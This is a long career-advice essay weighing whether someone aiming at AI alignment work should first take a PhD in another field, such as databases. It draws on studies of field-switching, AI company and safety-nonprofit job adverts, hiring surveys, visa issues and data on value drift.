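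Experimental skill should transfer more easily. A student testing whether a new index speeds up database queries has to compare it fairly with the old one, change one thing at a time and keep a record. Someone testing whether a training method makes a model more honest has to do the same.

Writing skill partly carries over to alignment. Graduate students in other fields learn to state a claim, support it and answer reviewers' objections. But reviewers at a database conference, for example, already agree that faster queries are good, so students who write for them get little practice at convincing sceptics that a problem is real, which alignment researchers often have to do.

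Judging whether a project will work is partly a general skill. Researchers in any field learn to distrust a result that looks too good. The guide recommends Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2019), which advises people to start with the steps that have the highest chance of failure relative to the time they take, so that they abandon a doomed project early. That advice works as well for databases as for alignment. But much of a good researcher's judgement comes from cases they remember. After twenty attempts to speed up queries, the student may see at once why the next one will run out of memory, but that experience won't help them guess whether a language model behaves differently when it can detect that someone is testing it.

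Gleave concedes that a PhD hardly teaches students to judge whether a result matters for safety. Years in a field with quick feedback could even hide the lack of that judgement. A database student can time a query and know within minutes whether an idea worked, but alignment researchers often want to know whether a method would still work on a model far more capable than any they can test. The guide says that people who do theoretical alignment research need especially good judgement for this reason.

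### The dispute over academic methods

Gleave's readers disagreed even about the experimental habits. One commenter's main objection to PhDs was that many teach bad methods of research and inference. The commenter wrote that some also reward fraud, and that many teach students to write in a way that sounds clever but hides the meaning. The commenter also thought that students learn to guard their ideas as property, and that this is bad for a whole field.

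The commenter accepted that many PhDs have none of these faults. But the commenter thought almost any other job would prepare a student for research better than a PhD if the student can't find an adviser who does clear, honest, high-quality research and treats colleagues with integrity.

Gleave agreed with much of this. He thought there were enough good advisers that nobody should settle for a bad one, and he warned about laboratories that put publishing above everything, ignore fraud or don't care when other people can't reproduce their results. He rejected the conclusion about other jobs, because even students with unremarkable advisers learn to use baselines, random seeds and confidence intervals.

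These habits matter because a method's score varies slightly with the random seed, which fixes chance elements of a training run such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, the existing method it has to beat. If a student runs each once, the new method will score higher half the time. If the student tries ten such methods, with one run each, there is a 91% chance that at least one will beat the baseline's single run, and the student could write a paper about it. If the student instead runs one new method and the baseline five times each, the chance that all five new runs beat all five baseline runs is 1 in 252.

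Gleave pointed out that students with flawed advisers also learn from classes, other students, postdoctoral researchers and peer review, and that part of a student's job is to decide whom to listen to.

Another participant thought the original complaint was too harsh, because people in every field pick up bad reasoning and face temptations to cheat. This participant worried more about advisers who are too stressed to train anyone, and had seen them do tremendous damage to students. Someone else advised new students that they don't have to do what the professor says.

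Both sides were reporting impressions, and nobody in the thread tried to count how many laboratories teach good or bad methods. They could both be right. A student can learn to report confidence intervals and still write badly. A student whose adviser wants only the best of ten runs will learn the opposite of what Gleave describes. But "almost any other job" seems too strong. Most programmers at an ordinary software company learn to test their code, but few ever have to ask whether an improvement was luck. A database student would, because the same query can take a different time on each run.

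### What the 1% leaves out

The neuroscientist who guessed that students spend under 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes valued their own PhD for its content rather than for that practice. If content is generally what makes a PhD valuable, the choice of subject matters far more than Gleave's essay implies. A neuroscientist who moves to alignment has years of knowledge about how brains learn and make decisions, while a database researcher's knowledge is useful in alignment mainly for building tools.

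However, the 1% covers only one of the five things a degree teaches. Students spend much of their remaining time running experiments, finding out why some failed and writing up the rest, and Gleave says a PhD teaches these skills well. The commenter also studied a subject unusually close to AI. A polymer chemist who later moved to alignment would probably have little use for what they knew about polymers, but might well benefit from the habit of careful measurement.

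### Whether only the first years help

The seventh-year student who advised treating only the first couple of years of a PhD as preparation was responding to a claim that alignment researchers need graduate-level education and a broad technical background. The student agreed that they need both, but saw a tension because PhD programmes are meant to produce specialists and are often broad only in the first year.

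A reply added that a bachelor's degree may not be enough, because universities don't usually teach much of the relevant technical material before graduate level. The seventh-year student thought people should decide separately, once enrolled, whether to finish the PhD.

By this argument, a taught master's looks like a good option. It offers the broad courses and can take as little as a year, so it delays direct work much less than a PhD. A master's in statistics or machine learning would also teach the database student more of what alignment researchers use than a PhD on queries would. But only a research master's would give them much practice at research.

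The argument fits American PhDs better than European ones. An American student can leave after two years with most of the broad training. A student in a programme like the one Linsefors took in Grenoble starts research almost immediately, so quitting after two years leaves them with an unfinished specialist project and few courses. European students usually get their broad training in a master's.

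The seventh-year student was also talking mainly about technical knowledge. Gleave expects students to start working on their own ideas only after the first year or two, so those who leave then miss most of the practice at choosing projects. Leaving early therefore makes more sense for aspiring research contributors than for future research leads, who have more reason to stay if they can spend the later years on alignment.

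### What happens to researchers who change field

Nobody in these discussions measured how well skills transfer. The nearest evidence comes from the publication records of scientists who changed topics. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed millions of papers and patents going back to the 1970s. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cited with those its author had cited in earlier work, from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap.

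They then checked how often papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Papers by authors who had barely moved reached that level 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers by authors who had moved furthest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and grew over the five decades. It also appeared when outside events changed what people worked on. For example, papers on COVID-19 were cited unusually often, but those by researchers from distant fields did worse than those by researchers from nearby ones.

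According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), Hill's team found support for the explanation that changing field carries a penalty because researchers leave behind the expertise, reputation and contacts they built in their old community. A new graduate has less of all three to lose, so the penalty should be smaller for changing field before a PhD than after one.

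Xiang and colleagues studied this stage using all 171,347 PhD applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5% applied to a programme outside the field of their last degree. The researchers measured the distance between the old and new fields by comparing the text of published abstracts in each. After they allowed for grades, test scores and other differences, an average-sized change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. That is about as much as a drop of 0.06 in grade point average.

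Students who changed field and got in also finished more slowly. At any given time, they were on average 10.7% less likely to graduate than similar students who had stayed in the same field. But they published about as much, received about as many citations, and were no more or less likely to produce exceptional work.

These results are encouraging for someone who plans to study one subject now and take a PhD in alignment later. They come from one university, though, and the admissions process may have hidden part of the penalty. If committees expect more of applicants from other fields, those they admit may be better in ways the data don't record. Getting a recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although that estimate was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance.

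### Who chooses to change, and how far

People who change fields differ from those who stay, so the pivot penalty might partly be a selection effect. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that scientists were less likely to move into AI in years when they published a lot, and more likely to move after long gaps without a paper. Some of them may have moved because their old research was going badly, and their later papers might have done poorly in any field. Hill's results on COVID-19 partly answer this objection, since the pandemic pulled in many people whose research had been going well.

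Other studies of changing topic contradict each other. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that scientists who switched topics often in their first twelve years published less overall, while those who switched often after that published more. At every stage, frequent switchers had fewer citations per paper. *Become a better you* (2021), which also draws on physics papers, reports the opposite for impact: larger changes of direction went with larger gains. However, Zeng's team compared scientists who switch often with scientists who don't, while *Become a better you* relates changes in a scientist's direction to changes in that same scientist's performance.

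Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, offer an explanation for some of the conflict. In their data, frequent switching also seemed to go with poorer performance, but the link disappeared once they accounted for successful scientists being less inclined to switch. They thought earlier researchers had erred by measuring either how often people switch or how far they move, but not both. A move from acoustics to lasers is much larger than one from statistics to machine learning.

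Yang and colleagues examined the records of 25,245 physicists and found that those who changed topic often but stayed close to what they knew performed best later on. These physicists received up to 19% more citations per future paper, and the advantage held for junior scientists too. The same was true in chemistry and biomedicine. Physicists who suddenly adopted this strategy also improved afterwards. Yang and colleagues think these physicists probably switched on purpose, but they can't prove that the change caused the improvement.

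This is an argument for the database student to change fields in several small steps rather than one large one. The student could move from databases to systems that train large models, and then to the tools that safety researchers use to test those models. At each step, they would reuse most of what they learned in the previous one. Each step would also take time, which is a serious drawback for anyone with short timelines.

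### Does the pivot penalty apply to alignment?

Alignment is a young field, which could make the penalty smaller. A physicist who moves into immunology competes with people who have studied the immune system for thirty years. Very few people have worked on alignment for half that long, and most of those who have did so before large language models existed, so a newcomer has less to catch up on. But the penalty on COVID-19 papers appeared when the field was only months old, so a field's newness alone doesn't protect outsiders. Researchers from neighbouring fields such as virology and epidemiology already had most of the skills needed to study COVID-19, just as machine learning researchers already have most of the skills needed for alignment.

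The measure may also fit alignment badly. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the study, raised concerns that it compared journals instead of fields and explored the benefits of changing direction too little. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. For example, papers that take an author in a new direction might collect their citations later. Alignment researchers publish much of their work in blog posts and company reports, which a comparison of journals would mostly miss. Citations are also a poor guide to whether research makes AI safer.

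Even if the penalty applies in full, it matters less for people who already have a doctorate than for people still choosing a subject. A physicist with a doctorate would do no alignment research by staying in physics, so even a reduced chance of writing an influential alignment paper is an improvement. Someone who has yet to choose a subject can still avoid most of the penalty, so it is a much better argument against their choosing a distant one.

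### Four fields compared

**Statistics and learning theory.** Some alignment researchers use almost exactly the knowledge a student would gain from writing a thesis on how quickly a model's errors shrink as it sees more data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure, and through it the model's behaviour in new situations. The paper draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour.

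Statisticians are also useful for measuring what AI can do. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic depended heavily on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and statisticians routinely choose between such analyses. A student from this field would mainly lack engineering experience and practice at judging what matters for safety. Of the four fields, this is the one where the thesis itself is most likely to be directly useful.

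**Neuroscience.** A student who records a mouse's brain cells while the mouse looks at pictures is trying to work out how a network represents things. Interpretability researchers try to do the same for AI models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They found an intermediate step inside the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Neuroscientists use the same logic when they stimulate or silence cells to see what changes. Jack Lindsey, the first author, did his PhD in computational neuroscience.

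A neuroscience student who spends five years analysing neural recordings learns much more that an alignment researcher needs than one who spends those years on surgery and animal care. The analysis methods also work on artificial networks, and the student will probably find the new work easier because a researcher can read every number inside a model and rerun it exactly.

**Philosophy.** Amanda Askell wrote her philosophy PhD on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinitely many people. She is now the main author of *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Her thesis topic contributes little to that work, but she had years of practice at finding cases where a principle gives the wrong answer and restating the principle more precisely.

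Such skills are also in demand in conceptual alignment research, which *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* describes as closer to philosophy than to mathematics. But philosophers usually lack the programming and experimental skills that most alignment jobs require. In 2022, the guide identified only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, that hired people to contribute to theoretical work led by others. If such posts are still rare, most philosophers who want to do theory have to be good enough to lead it, which makes philosophy a riskier choice than statistics for someone unsure of their ability.

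**A laboratory science with no link to AI.** Suppose a biochemistry student spends a PhD growing protein crystals to determine the proteins' shapes. No major alignment agenda uses that knowledge. The student learns to run controlled experiments and write papers, but each experiment may take weeks, so they see fewer ideas succeed or fail than a student who works on a computer. Long hours in the lab also leave less time to learn about alignment, as Critch warned.

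Laboratory skill is more useful elsewhere in AI safety. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI models solve practical problems that arise in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities. Developers need tests like this to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and only people who have done such experiments could write good questions for them. A biochemist who wants to reduce existential risk from AI could therefore use what they already know to work on these tests, whereas in alignment they would be starting almost from the beginning.

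The database student falls somewhere between the statistician and the biochemist, though a lot could depend on the exact topic. Some database researchers study provenance, or how to trace an answer back to the records that produced it. Alignment researchers have a similar problem when they try to find which training examples made a model behave as it does. A thesis on provenance might be acceptable to a database professor and still prepare the student for that work, while a thesis on making queries a few milliseconds faster probably wouldn't prepare them for it.

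## What credentials and contacts are worth

In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, Wehner calls machine learning and AI safety "very non-credentialist" and says that employers want to see good work, whether or not the applicant has a degree. bilalchughtai thinks many institutions that matter for AI safety do rely on degrees, especially large ones that can't judge technical ability for themselves, and that government agencies rely on them more than small start-ups do. The two claims are compatible because they are mostly about different employers.

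### When a degree persuades an employer

Economists call a degree a signal when an employer can use it to infer something about an applicant that the employer can't observe directly. Capable people are more likely to have a PhD, so an employer can reasonably prefer applicants who have one, even if the PhD taught them nothing. How much the degree helps an applicant depends on what else the employer knows about them.

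Suppose, using invented numbers, that one applicant in five can do a certain job. Half of the capable applicants have a PhD, and so do one in ten of the others. The employer can also test applicants. Nine in ten capable applicants and one in ten of the others pass a fair test. With a very good test, the figures are 99 in 100 and 1 in 100. The table gives the chance that an applicant is capable.

| What the employer knows | Applicant with a PhD | Applicant without |
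|---|---|---|
| Only whether they have a PhD | 56% | 12% |
| They also passed a fair test | 92% | 56% |
| They also passed a very good test | 99% | 93% |

The PhD adds only six percentage points after the very good test but 36 after the fair test, so an employer with a rough way of judging people has good reason to look at their degrees as well.

A public portfolio can do the same job as a test. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the heads of 38 AI safety organisations strongly recommended that people preparing for a job in the field publish projects, blog posts and tools. These let an employer see that someone can do the work and takes initiative. The published advice doesn't mention degrees.

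A portfolio helps only if the employer can tell good work from bad. An alignment researcher can read the code for an experiment and see whether the comparison was fair, but a personnel officer in a ministry probably can't, and may have to rely on whether the applicant has a doctorate. Portfolios may also be losing some value because AI can now write much of the code, so a polished project shows less clearly what its owner can do.

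A credential can be worth more to the applicant than to the world. If a PhD only helps the database student beat an equally good applicant, the employer gains nothing, and AI safety loses whatever the student could have done in those five years.

### AI companies

Anthropic is probably the AI company closest to Wehner's description. Its advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed formal certifications and education credentials among the things candidates need not have, though it set a minimum of a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. In a June version, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), Anthropic added that applicants could show a background in a relevant field through coursework, training or work. It also wanted significant engineering experience and some experience of AI research. The database student already has enough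 education for this job and mainly lacks the experience.

OpenAI's preferences vary from job to job. For *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, it named no degree and told applicants they didn't need earlier experience in safety. It wanted people who had shown strength in engineering or quantitative research and had a good feel for how the most advanced models behave. For *Researcher, Alignment*, it preferred a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, data science, cognitive science or a similar field.

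For its senior post of *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, OpenAI accepted a "Ph.D. or other degree" in computer science or a related field, but also hoped for at least four years of experience in AI safety and four in research engineering. Someone who spends five years on a database PhD finishes with none of the four years of AI safety experience they could have gained at a safety organisation in that time.

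Google DeepMind required a PhD for research scientists in 2022, but no longer does for every such post. Its listing for *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree in a technical subject or equivalent practical experience. Applicants also need to have worked somewhere that develops frontier AI, which rules out most people coming straight from university. The minimum for *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) is similar, with three years in software or machine learning.

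A PhD still appears in the requirements for some senior posts. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) requires one in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience, and the database student would meet that requirement after graduating. But the post also requires six years' experience in machine learning algorithms and language modelling, and at least one publication in a machine learning venue, and five years of papers on database queries would meet neither requirement.

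In these technical jobs, the field of the degree matters mostly because of the experience that comes with it, but it matters more directly when the job is about the field itself. For *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind accepts a PhD in political science, philosophy, economics, law or several other subjects, or equivalent experience. Applicants also need two years of AI research, so a philosopher who had never worked on AI wouldn't qualify.

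All eight posts are advertised as open to people without a PhD. That supports Wehner, but most of the people these companies hire could still have PhDs. The adverts also describe what the companies want now, and the database student would be applying in 2033.

Many jobs at AI companies aren't in research. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of adverts on 80,000 Hours' job board, up to March 2026. Of 645 postings at AI companies, 48.7% called for information security skills and 37.1% for research skills. A database thesis on protecting stored data might therefore qualify someone for more of these jobs than one on speed.

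MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that AI companies separate safety research from building safety measures into their products. For the product work, they want senior software engineers with years of industry experience, and they often move people over from other teams. Someone who wants to do that work should probably take an engineering job instead of doing a PhD.

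### Safety nonprofits

Staff at a research nonprofit can usually judge an applicant's work because they do similar work, but they lack the time to train anyone. The people MATS Research interviewed said senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. The best evidence was having worked with the applicant, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Either counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

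MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, and it has a stake in this finding because its fellowship gives people that kind of evidence. But the finding is plausible, because months of working with someone are a much better test than an interview, and a degree adds little after that. A public portfolio may still get a stranger into the fellowship or trial where someone can watch them work.

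BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers wanted a strong track record, which could mean years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. Few people have five years of experience in AI safety, so these organisations also consider people who have done excellent work on similar projects elsewhere. They still want evidence that applicants have thought seriously about AI risk, partly because they can't match the salaries of big technology companies.

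This is encouraging for the database student, since a database system that other people rely on is an impressive project to show, though an engineer could also build one at a company. The managers wanted research leads to be recognised experts with publications and collaborators. A PhD is a common way to get both, and 80,000 Hours calls it practically the default for aspiring research leads.

These organisations advertise few jobs for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow", or the employer wanted at most two years' experience. Another 46% had a senior title. Organisations also fill some jobs through their networks without advertising them, which makes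 it even harder for someone with no contacts to get hired.

With only four jobs to compete for, a new graduate may understandably want to spend several years gaining experience first, but it has to be experience that employers will still want. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expected AI to reduce their need for junior technical staff within two to five years. They expected to need more people with research taste and strategic judgement, and more who can direct AI systems well. By 2033, a PhD that mainly shows someone can carry out a professor's experiments may not impress them much.

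### Governments and policy organisations

bilalchughtai gives no figures for his claim about governments, but it makes sense wherever the people hiring can't judge technical work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, may be an exception. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* includes 215 postings there, of which 54.4% called for research skills and 33% for software engineering. In other public bodies, only 11.7% called for software engineering. An institute with that many researchers and engineers should be able to judge a technical applicant's work, so a degree probably matters less there than in an ordinary ministry. The data don't include degree requirements, so they can't confirm this.

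For policy jobs, experience of government seems to matter more than a doctorate. According to 80,000 Hours, one to three years of general policy experience is plenty to start having an impact. This experience can include building relationships, learning how legislation works, contributing to public consultations and legal work. BlueDot also found that organisations want their policy leads to have worked directly with government.

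MATS Research interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, but the governance interviewees described a similar gap. Many technically strong applicants don't know which government agencies exist or how officials make policy. Much of policymaking is hard to learn from reading, since it involves timing, working with people who disagree, and accepting partial victories. The interviewees recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

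A PhD can still help at think tanks, where many researchers have one. The subject matters more there than in engineering. A political scientist who spends five years studying how regulators write rules learns part of what policy employers want. A database student wouldn't learn this from a PhD, and would probably do better with two years in a government technology office, even without the doctorate.

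Some of the shortages have nothing to do with academic qualifications. The heads of organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed had trouble finding Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. A European graduate interested in AI policy may already have something employers find scarce.

### The right to work

For some people, a PhD is worth taking mainly because it lets them move to the United States. In 2024, a commenter on bilalchughtai's essay called American higher education one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work there, especially for junior people and those with an unusual work history. The commenter added that, with funding, it is also far cheaper than almost any other route.

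A job offer can't always replace that route. Anthropic sponsors visas and employs an immigration lawyer, but it warns that it can't get a visa for every role or candidate. Location matters for many of these jobs. Anthropic prefers applicants for its alignment post to be based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and OpenAI expects its agent safety researchers to be in its San Francisco office three days a week. Some posts are in London, including Google DeepMind's research engineering job, so people who can work in Britain but not in the US still have options.

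A place on a PhD programme comes with permission to study, which isn't the same as permission to take a job afterwards. A student who starts in 2027 will need the second in 2033, under whatever rules apply by then. Before accepting, the database student should ask the university's immigration office what the current rules allow:

- paid internships or fellowships at other organisations during the degree;
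- staying to work after graduating, and for how long;
- staying after leaving the degree early.

A foreign student's right to stay normally depends on being enrolled, so quitting might mean leaving the country unless a new employer can arrange a permit in time. This makes the freedom to quit less valuable to that student, so it matters more to have an adviser who allows alignment work during the degree.

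### What an ordinary department offers

Any decent department can introduce a student to people who will be useful later. Professors write letters of recommendation, which matter for academic posts. Fellow students become co-authors, and some will later work at AI companies. A student who publishes good papers also gains standing with mainstream researchers, who may then take the student's views on safety more seriously.

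Safety organisations give much less weight to letters from professors than to letters from safety researchers they know, who can compare the student with others. One complaint in the MATS Research interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS Research suggests that mentors use a standard form to assess each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. A database professor could describe a student in the same detail, but a safety organisation still wouldn't know how high the professor's standards are, or whether skill with databases predicts skill in alignment.

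In a department where nobody works on safety, students also have no one to tell them that they have chosen a poor problem. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns against places with no active AI safety community or AI industry, because being close to other safety researchers, and to people who might use the results, leads to better ideas. The database student might do alignment research at weekends and spend a year on a question that safety researchers had already dropped. A ten-minute conversation with someone who followed the field could have prevented that.

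A student can partly make up for an isolated department by visiting Berkeley, Boston or London, which bilalchughtai lists as centres of AI safety. Visiting is easier for a student on a fellowship than for one who has to teach every week or keep a professor's servers running. In the comments, he advised applicants to think more about whether an adviser shares their interests than about the university.

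### New supervisors

People who stay in other fields could help AI safety grow. A professor of databases who takes AI risk seriously can discuss it with colleagues who don't read safety forums, and can accept students who want to work on it. If everyone who cares about AI risk avoids such departments, those students will have fewer places to do that work.

The shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others makes this argument stronger. bilalchughtai thinks more people should consider setting up a safety lab as a professor at a prestigious university. A PhD in databases could be enough to get a job in a computer science department, though the department would at first expect the new hire to research and teach databases.

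But training new professors takes a long time. If the database student starts in autumn 2027, takes the median 5.7 years and becomes a professor at once, their first doctoral student can start in autumn 2033 and will finish in about 2039. The chance that human alignment research still matters by then is 44% with a ten-year half-life and 20% with a five-year one. A doctoral student with an alignment thesis would do useful work before graduating, so the benefits would begin somewhat earlier. But most new professors do a postdoc first, and many people with PhDs never become professors.

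Persuading people who are already professors is much faster. A student who gets a database professor interested in tracing a model's behaviour to its training data may create a supervisor for the next safety applicant within a year or two. The professor would know how to train researchers but not yet which safety questions matter, and so might need a co-supervisor from AI safety. This is an advantage of being in an ordinary department, even for a student who doesn't finish the degree.

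The argument is weaker for students who are isolated from safety researchers. A database student who rarely talks to them may pass on an outdated idea of what safety research needs to a professor, who would then supervise theses on the wrong questions. The student has to keep up with both fields to be a useful link between them.

### Fellowships and shared offices

People can make contacts in AI safety without spending five years on a PhD. A MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks, about 4% of the length of the median computing PhD, and future employers may already know the fellow's mentor. According to MATS Research, organisations recruit through fellowships because they can watch someone work for months. The organisation heads that 80,000 Hours surveyed also recommended fellowships at Talos, the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA in Cambridge, and Pivotal.

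Several respondents said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give people enough background in AI safety to get hired outside technical research, if they are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience. BlueDot's introductory course is free and takes 30 hours, so the database student could finish it before deciding about the PhD.

Shared offices bring together people from several safety organisations. A visitor can ask over lunch whether a project is worth doing, and hear about jobs before anyone advertises them. A PhD student can use such an office for a summer, but someone who only needs the contacts can use one without doing a degree.

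But three months is often too short to judge someone reliably. Some employers told MATS Research that they couldn't tell from a fellowship project whether someone could work well independently or only under close supervision. An adviser who has watched a student for five years can tell, which is a strong argument for a PhD with an adviser whom safety organisations trust. The MATS extension also gives mentors more time to find out.

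Other employers wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people. If such trials become common, they would especially help applicants with neither a PhD nor a well-known mentor, because employers would see their work directly.

The database student can also do a fellowship one summer during the PhD, if their adviser and any visa allow it. A mentor could then vouch for them in AI safety, and a professor in computer science. But the safety contacts would come from the fellowship, so the student shouldn't count them as a benefit of the PhD when deciding whether to accept the offer.

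## Whether people drift away from the problem

A student could finish the database PhD with useful skills and a recommendation from a safety mentor, and still never work on AI safety. Drift means moving away from the original problem, either because the student's values change or only because their topics, habits and colleagues do. Drift is a bigger worry for a non-alignment degree than for an alignment thesis, because the student has to decide again, at about thirty, to work on the problem.

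### What counts as drift

Suppose Ruth, Karl and Ines all start database PhDs planning to work on alignment afterwards, and none of them does. Ruth has stopped caring much about the risk and wants interesting work with regular hours. Karl still thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and would like to help, but he has a paper on indexing to finish and an offer from a cloud company, so he keeps putting alignment off until next year. Ines has read a lot about AI safety, decided that governments are less prepared than researchers, and taken a policy job.

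Ruth and Karl have both drifted, Ruth because her values changed and Karl because his topic did, though his values haven't. Ines changed her mind for a reason and still works on the original problem, so she hasn't failed. She also wouldn't have failed if she had studied the arguments for AI risk carefully and found them weak. Ord's case for course setting depends on people being willing to change direction like this.

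Karl may tell himself that he is in Ines's position. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, distinguishes people who rationalise a choice as the most ethical one from people who admit they are trading ethics off against other things they want. Karl could ask whether his reason would have convinced him before he enrolled, and whether it would still convince him if the alignment job paid more.

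A commenter objected that Savoie had put too much weight on values. Someone who moves to a city with no like-minded colleagues may care as much as before but find it harder to act. The commenter thought actions usually change first and values follow, because people infer what they value from what they do. If that is right, after a few years at the cloud company Karl may feel as Ruth does. Until then, a good job offer would probably do more for him than another argument about AI risk.

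A student shouldn't try to rule out every change in their values, either. *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, an undergraduate thesis based on eighteen interviews, suggests being less confident in concrete values, such as which intervention most deserves one's time, than in broad ones, such as caring about the world.

### How a student's topic changes

**Publishing.** Suppose the database student has two ideas in the second year, one for faster queries and one for tracing a model's answers back to its training data. Reviewers at a database conference accept the paper on queries and reject the other as off topic. The professor cites the accepted paper in a grant application, and the grant pays for a follow-up. By the fourth year the student has three papers on queries, though they never decided to give up the other idea. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, Wehner describes the same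 pressure on academics generally. To win grants, they need papers in prestigious journals and topics that a funding committee considers worthwhile, so many crowd into fashionable areas.

**Colleagues.** People learn what good work is partly from whoever sits near them. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay from the summer of 2026, describes a summer at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area office shared by people from many AI safety organisations. The stay changed who the writer talked to and which career choices seemed reasonable. A colleague there was bothered to find that he had picked up other people's gestures and way of speaking. If one summer among safety researchers can influence people this much, five years among database researchers can probably draw them away from AI safety just as strongly.

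Growing expertise can lead a student away from alignment through a series of choices, each reasonable given the last. By the fourth year, the student might need four months to write another paper on queries and a year to write a first one on alignment. With job applications due in ten months, the student writes about queries. The next paper on queries then takes three months, so switching looks even slower by comparison.

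**Sunk cost.** A student may stay with databases because leaving would seem to waste the years already spent. Expertise gained in those years is a fair reason to stay, since it affects what the student can do next, but the time itself is not. The two are easy to confuse near the end of a PhD. Finishing the last year may well be worthwhile, but that doesn't justify spending another five years on databases.

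**Offers at graduation.** Companies that run large databases want people who can make those databases faster, and they can pay many times a student's stipend. A 30-year-old graduate with a partner and no savings has good reasons to accept. Many of the people Savoie saw drift had been through a change such as leaving university for work, moving city, marrying or having children, and graduation can bring several of these at once. The graduate may intend to stay only two years, but colleagues and expertise in the new job continue to draw them away from the problem.

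The commenter who objected to Savoie's emphasis on values had recently had a baby, and found that people in effective altruism assumed she no longer wanted a high-impact career. News of opportunities there often travels by word of mouth, so people who seem to have lost interest hear about fewer of them and may contribute less. A student who spends five years in a database laboratory could have the same problem.

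Savoie concluded from all this that long periods of building skills are risky, especially if the skills are broad and lead to attractive jobs that do little good. Contrary to the usual advice to keep one's options open, Savoie suggested choosing credentials that are harder to use elsewhere, such as a degree in development economics instead of general economics. On that view, a database PhD is a poor choice, because employers everywhere want it and it has no particular connection to AI safety. But a narrow degree would leave someone like Ines with fewer ways to act on a good reason for changing course.

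### What follow-ups have found

No study seems to have followed people who took a degree outside alignment intending to return to AI safety. The closest figures are for people in effective altruism, many of whom worry about AI.

Savoie looked back at 38 acquaintances from about five years earlier. All had considered themselves part of the movement for at least six months and had acted on it, such as by working for one of its organisations or pledging to donate. Sixteen had been roughly as committed as someone who gives away half their income, and 9 of them still were. The other 22 had been about as committed as someone who gives 10%, and 8 of them still were. Most of the people Savoie talked to about this had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

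A sample of one person's acquaintances is weak evidence. Savoie thought it probably made drift look too rare, because people tend to stay friends with those who remain involved. The sample also mixes people who left with people who only became less active. Savoie later estimated that about three quarters of the very committed people who drifted had dropped to the 10% level, so only about 2 of the 16 left altogether.

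In *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, Todd (2020) put this alongside five other estimates. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and working on anything it commonly considers high-impact.

| People followed | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 38 acquaintances of Savoie | 5 years | 55% less committed or gone |
| 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011 | 9 years | 18% dropped out, 12% less involved |
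| 69 people on the guest list of a 2014 weekend retreat | 6 years | 14% dropped out |
| About 1,500 respondents to a 2014 survey of the movement | 4 years | about 40% gone |
| About 27 people whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated most highly | about 2 years | none dropped out |
| People who had pledged 10% of their income | 5 years, projected | about 23% stopped |

Most of these samples are tiny. The 2011 team was mostly students who volunteered a few hours a week, and the retreat guest list included people who had only just heard of effective altruism. For both groups, Todd and his colleagues relied partly on their own knowledge of who was still involved.

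The surveys cover more people but don't distinguish people who left from people who stopped answering. Wildeford tried two methods in *EA Survey 2018*. Only 15% of the 2015 respondents who gave an e-mail address answered the 2018 survey with the same address. He also compared the number of respondents in earlier years with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by that year, which suggested that about 60% stayed for four or five years. He trusted the second method more because people change addresses. But it misses some departures, because someone who joined early and first answered in 2018 offsets someone who left.

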